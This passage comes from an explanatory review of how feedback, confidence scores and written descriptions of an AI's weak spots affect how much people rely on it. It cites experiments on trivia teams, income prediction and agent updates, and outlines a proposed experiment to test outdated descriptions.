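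Feedback also often appears to go unused. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, revisited their experiment with one assistant and three tasks, in which people's estimates of the assistant's accuracy had moved only about half as far as they should have. They found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback, while the rest changed by about the right amount. Some people may have ignored the feedback, and others may have changed their minds slightly without reporting it.

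People do better when they care about the outcome. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. Players knew nothing about the AIs at first and learned by watching them play. A wrong answer could lose a team points and the chance to answer, so teams could mute an AI teammate that kept getting answers wrong.

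Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. On questions that teams discussed with their AIs, inaccuracies fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost points. A description read before the game might have prevented some of those losses, but no team received one.

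A description can therefore help more when people see results less often. A trivia team sees dozens of results in an afternoon. If the treasurer has the agent split one workbook a year, and the agent makes a serious error in one job out of five, the first error will come after five years on average, and the treasurer may not notice it.

### Figures for similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to testing a description against the simpler alternatives. They asked 272 people to use details such as age, job and education to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. After ten practice decisions, participants made 40 decisions for a bonus of up to $4 and learned after each one whether they had been right.

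Four groups of participants saw the answers of an AI that was right 80% of the time. The first group saw only the answers, the second also read the 80% figure, and the third also saw the AI's confidence in each answer. The fourth also saw the AI's overall accuracy beside its accuracy on "similar individuals". To calculate accuracy on similar individuals, the researchers trained a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions, to sort people into subgroups on which the AI did well or badly.

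| Information | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answers only | 79.0% |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| With confidence scores | 82.5% |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and that comparison is not randomised because the researchers recruited the group without AI separately. The paper reports no test of the more useful comparison, with people who saw only the AI's answers. The reported spread of scores implies a standard error of about 1.7 points for such a difference. The 3.5-point lead for confidence scores is therefore borderline significant, and the 2.5-point lead for similar cases could easily be chance.

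Ratings of trust and understanding did not differ between the groups, but people who saw confidence scores or figures for similar cases followed wrong answers less often when those numbers were low. Behzad and colleagues conclude that the figures for similar cases calibrated trust slightly better than confidence scores, but the difference between those two groups was not significant.

Participants also never learned what made the cases similar, so the figures were not quite descriptions. A sentence such as "often wrong about self-employed people" would have given them a rule they could remember and question.

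### Descriptions that have gone out of date

An outdated warning can lead people to ignore the AI where it has become more accurate than they are. In the example of 100 reviews, suppose an update improves the AI from 8 to 18 right on the 20 short reviews, but the old warning stays up. Someone who gets 16 of those reviews right alone used to gain eight correct answers by ignoring the AI there, but now loses two by doing so.

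An update may also introduce a weakness that the description doesn't mention. This could do more harm, since people who have read that the AI makes errors only on short reviews have good reason to be less careful with longer ones. Behzad and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They showed some people confidence scores or figures for similar cases alongside the AI's answers, and chose the cases so that these numbers were reassuringly high for half of the AI's errors. These people accepted those errors more often than people who saw only the answers. An outdated statement that a system is reliable on some kind of case would probably have a similar effect.

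Simply announcing an update may not help much, because people tend to assume updates are improvements. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites earlier work in which users kept trusting systems that had become worse. In the paper's own experiment, participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. The agent then changed its behaviour five times, for better or worse. One group read only that the agent had changed. The other groups saw the old and new versions side by side, on either the grid where they had given the corrections, a random grid, or the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

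Participants who saw the most revealing grid were significantly better at judging whether an update had helped, and the demonstrations countered their tendency to assume that it had. Solomon and colleagues used demonstrations rather than written descriptions, and a grid game is much simpler than a chatbot. Still, the finding suggests that a revised description should state what has changed, for example "no longer weak on short reviews, but now often wrong on reviews that mention prices". Otherwise, users have to work out for themselves which old habits to drop.

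### What a decisive experiment would need

Studies have not yet shown whether sentences calibrate reliance better than the same information in another form. An experiment could settle this using an AI that is right on 40% of short reviews and 90% of longer ones. One group would read those two percentages in a table. A second would study ten short reviews, of which the AI got four right, and ten longer ones, of which it got nine right. A third would read a sentence, such as "wrong on six out of ten reviews of under 50 words, but on only one in ten longer ones". A fourth would read a neutral text of the same length, such as one about where the reviews came from, because any message about the AI might make people more careful. A fifth would see only the AI's answers.

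Half of each group would see the right answer after every decision. Researchers could then find out whether a description still helps people who get feedback, and how many mistakes it prevents while they learn.

Participants would need something to lose, such as a bonus that grows with right answers and shrinks with wrong ones. Ideally, they would be professionals doing their own kind of work, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without relevant expertise. The experiment should also run over several sessions to test whether people remember the description and keep acting on it.

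Midway through the study, the researchers would replace the model with one that handles short reviews well but has a new weak spot. Some participants would receive a corrected description, some would keep the old description, and some would learn only that the model had changed. This would directly measure the harm from an outdated description.

Most participants would give a first answer before seeing the AI's, so that the researchers could calculate RAIR, RSR and the two kinds of loss. Answering first may make people think harder than they would at work, so a smaller group should see the AI's answer straight away. Participants would also estimate the chance that the AI is right on selected cases, so that the researchers could distinguish knowing about a weak spot from acting on it.

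The study by Behzad and colleagues included a bonus, repeated decisions and feedback, but no written descriptions of the AI, examples or change of model. Gor and colleagues ran a tournament with motivated experts and new AI teammates from round to round, but without descriptions of the AI. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance on a dynamic control task.

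The experiment would have to be large, because the effects of a sentence and a small table probably differ only modestly. If individual scores vary as much as they did on the income task, the experiment would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy, compared with the roughly 23 per group that Cabrera and colleagues had.
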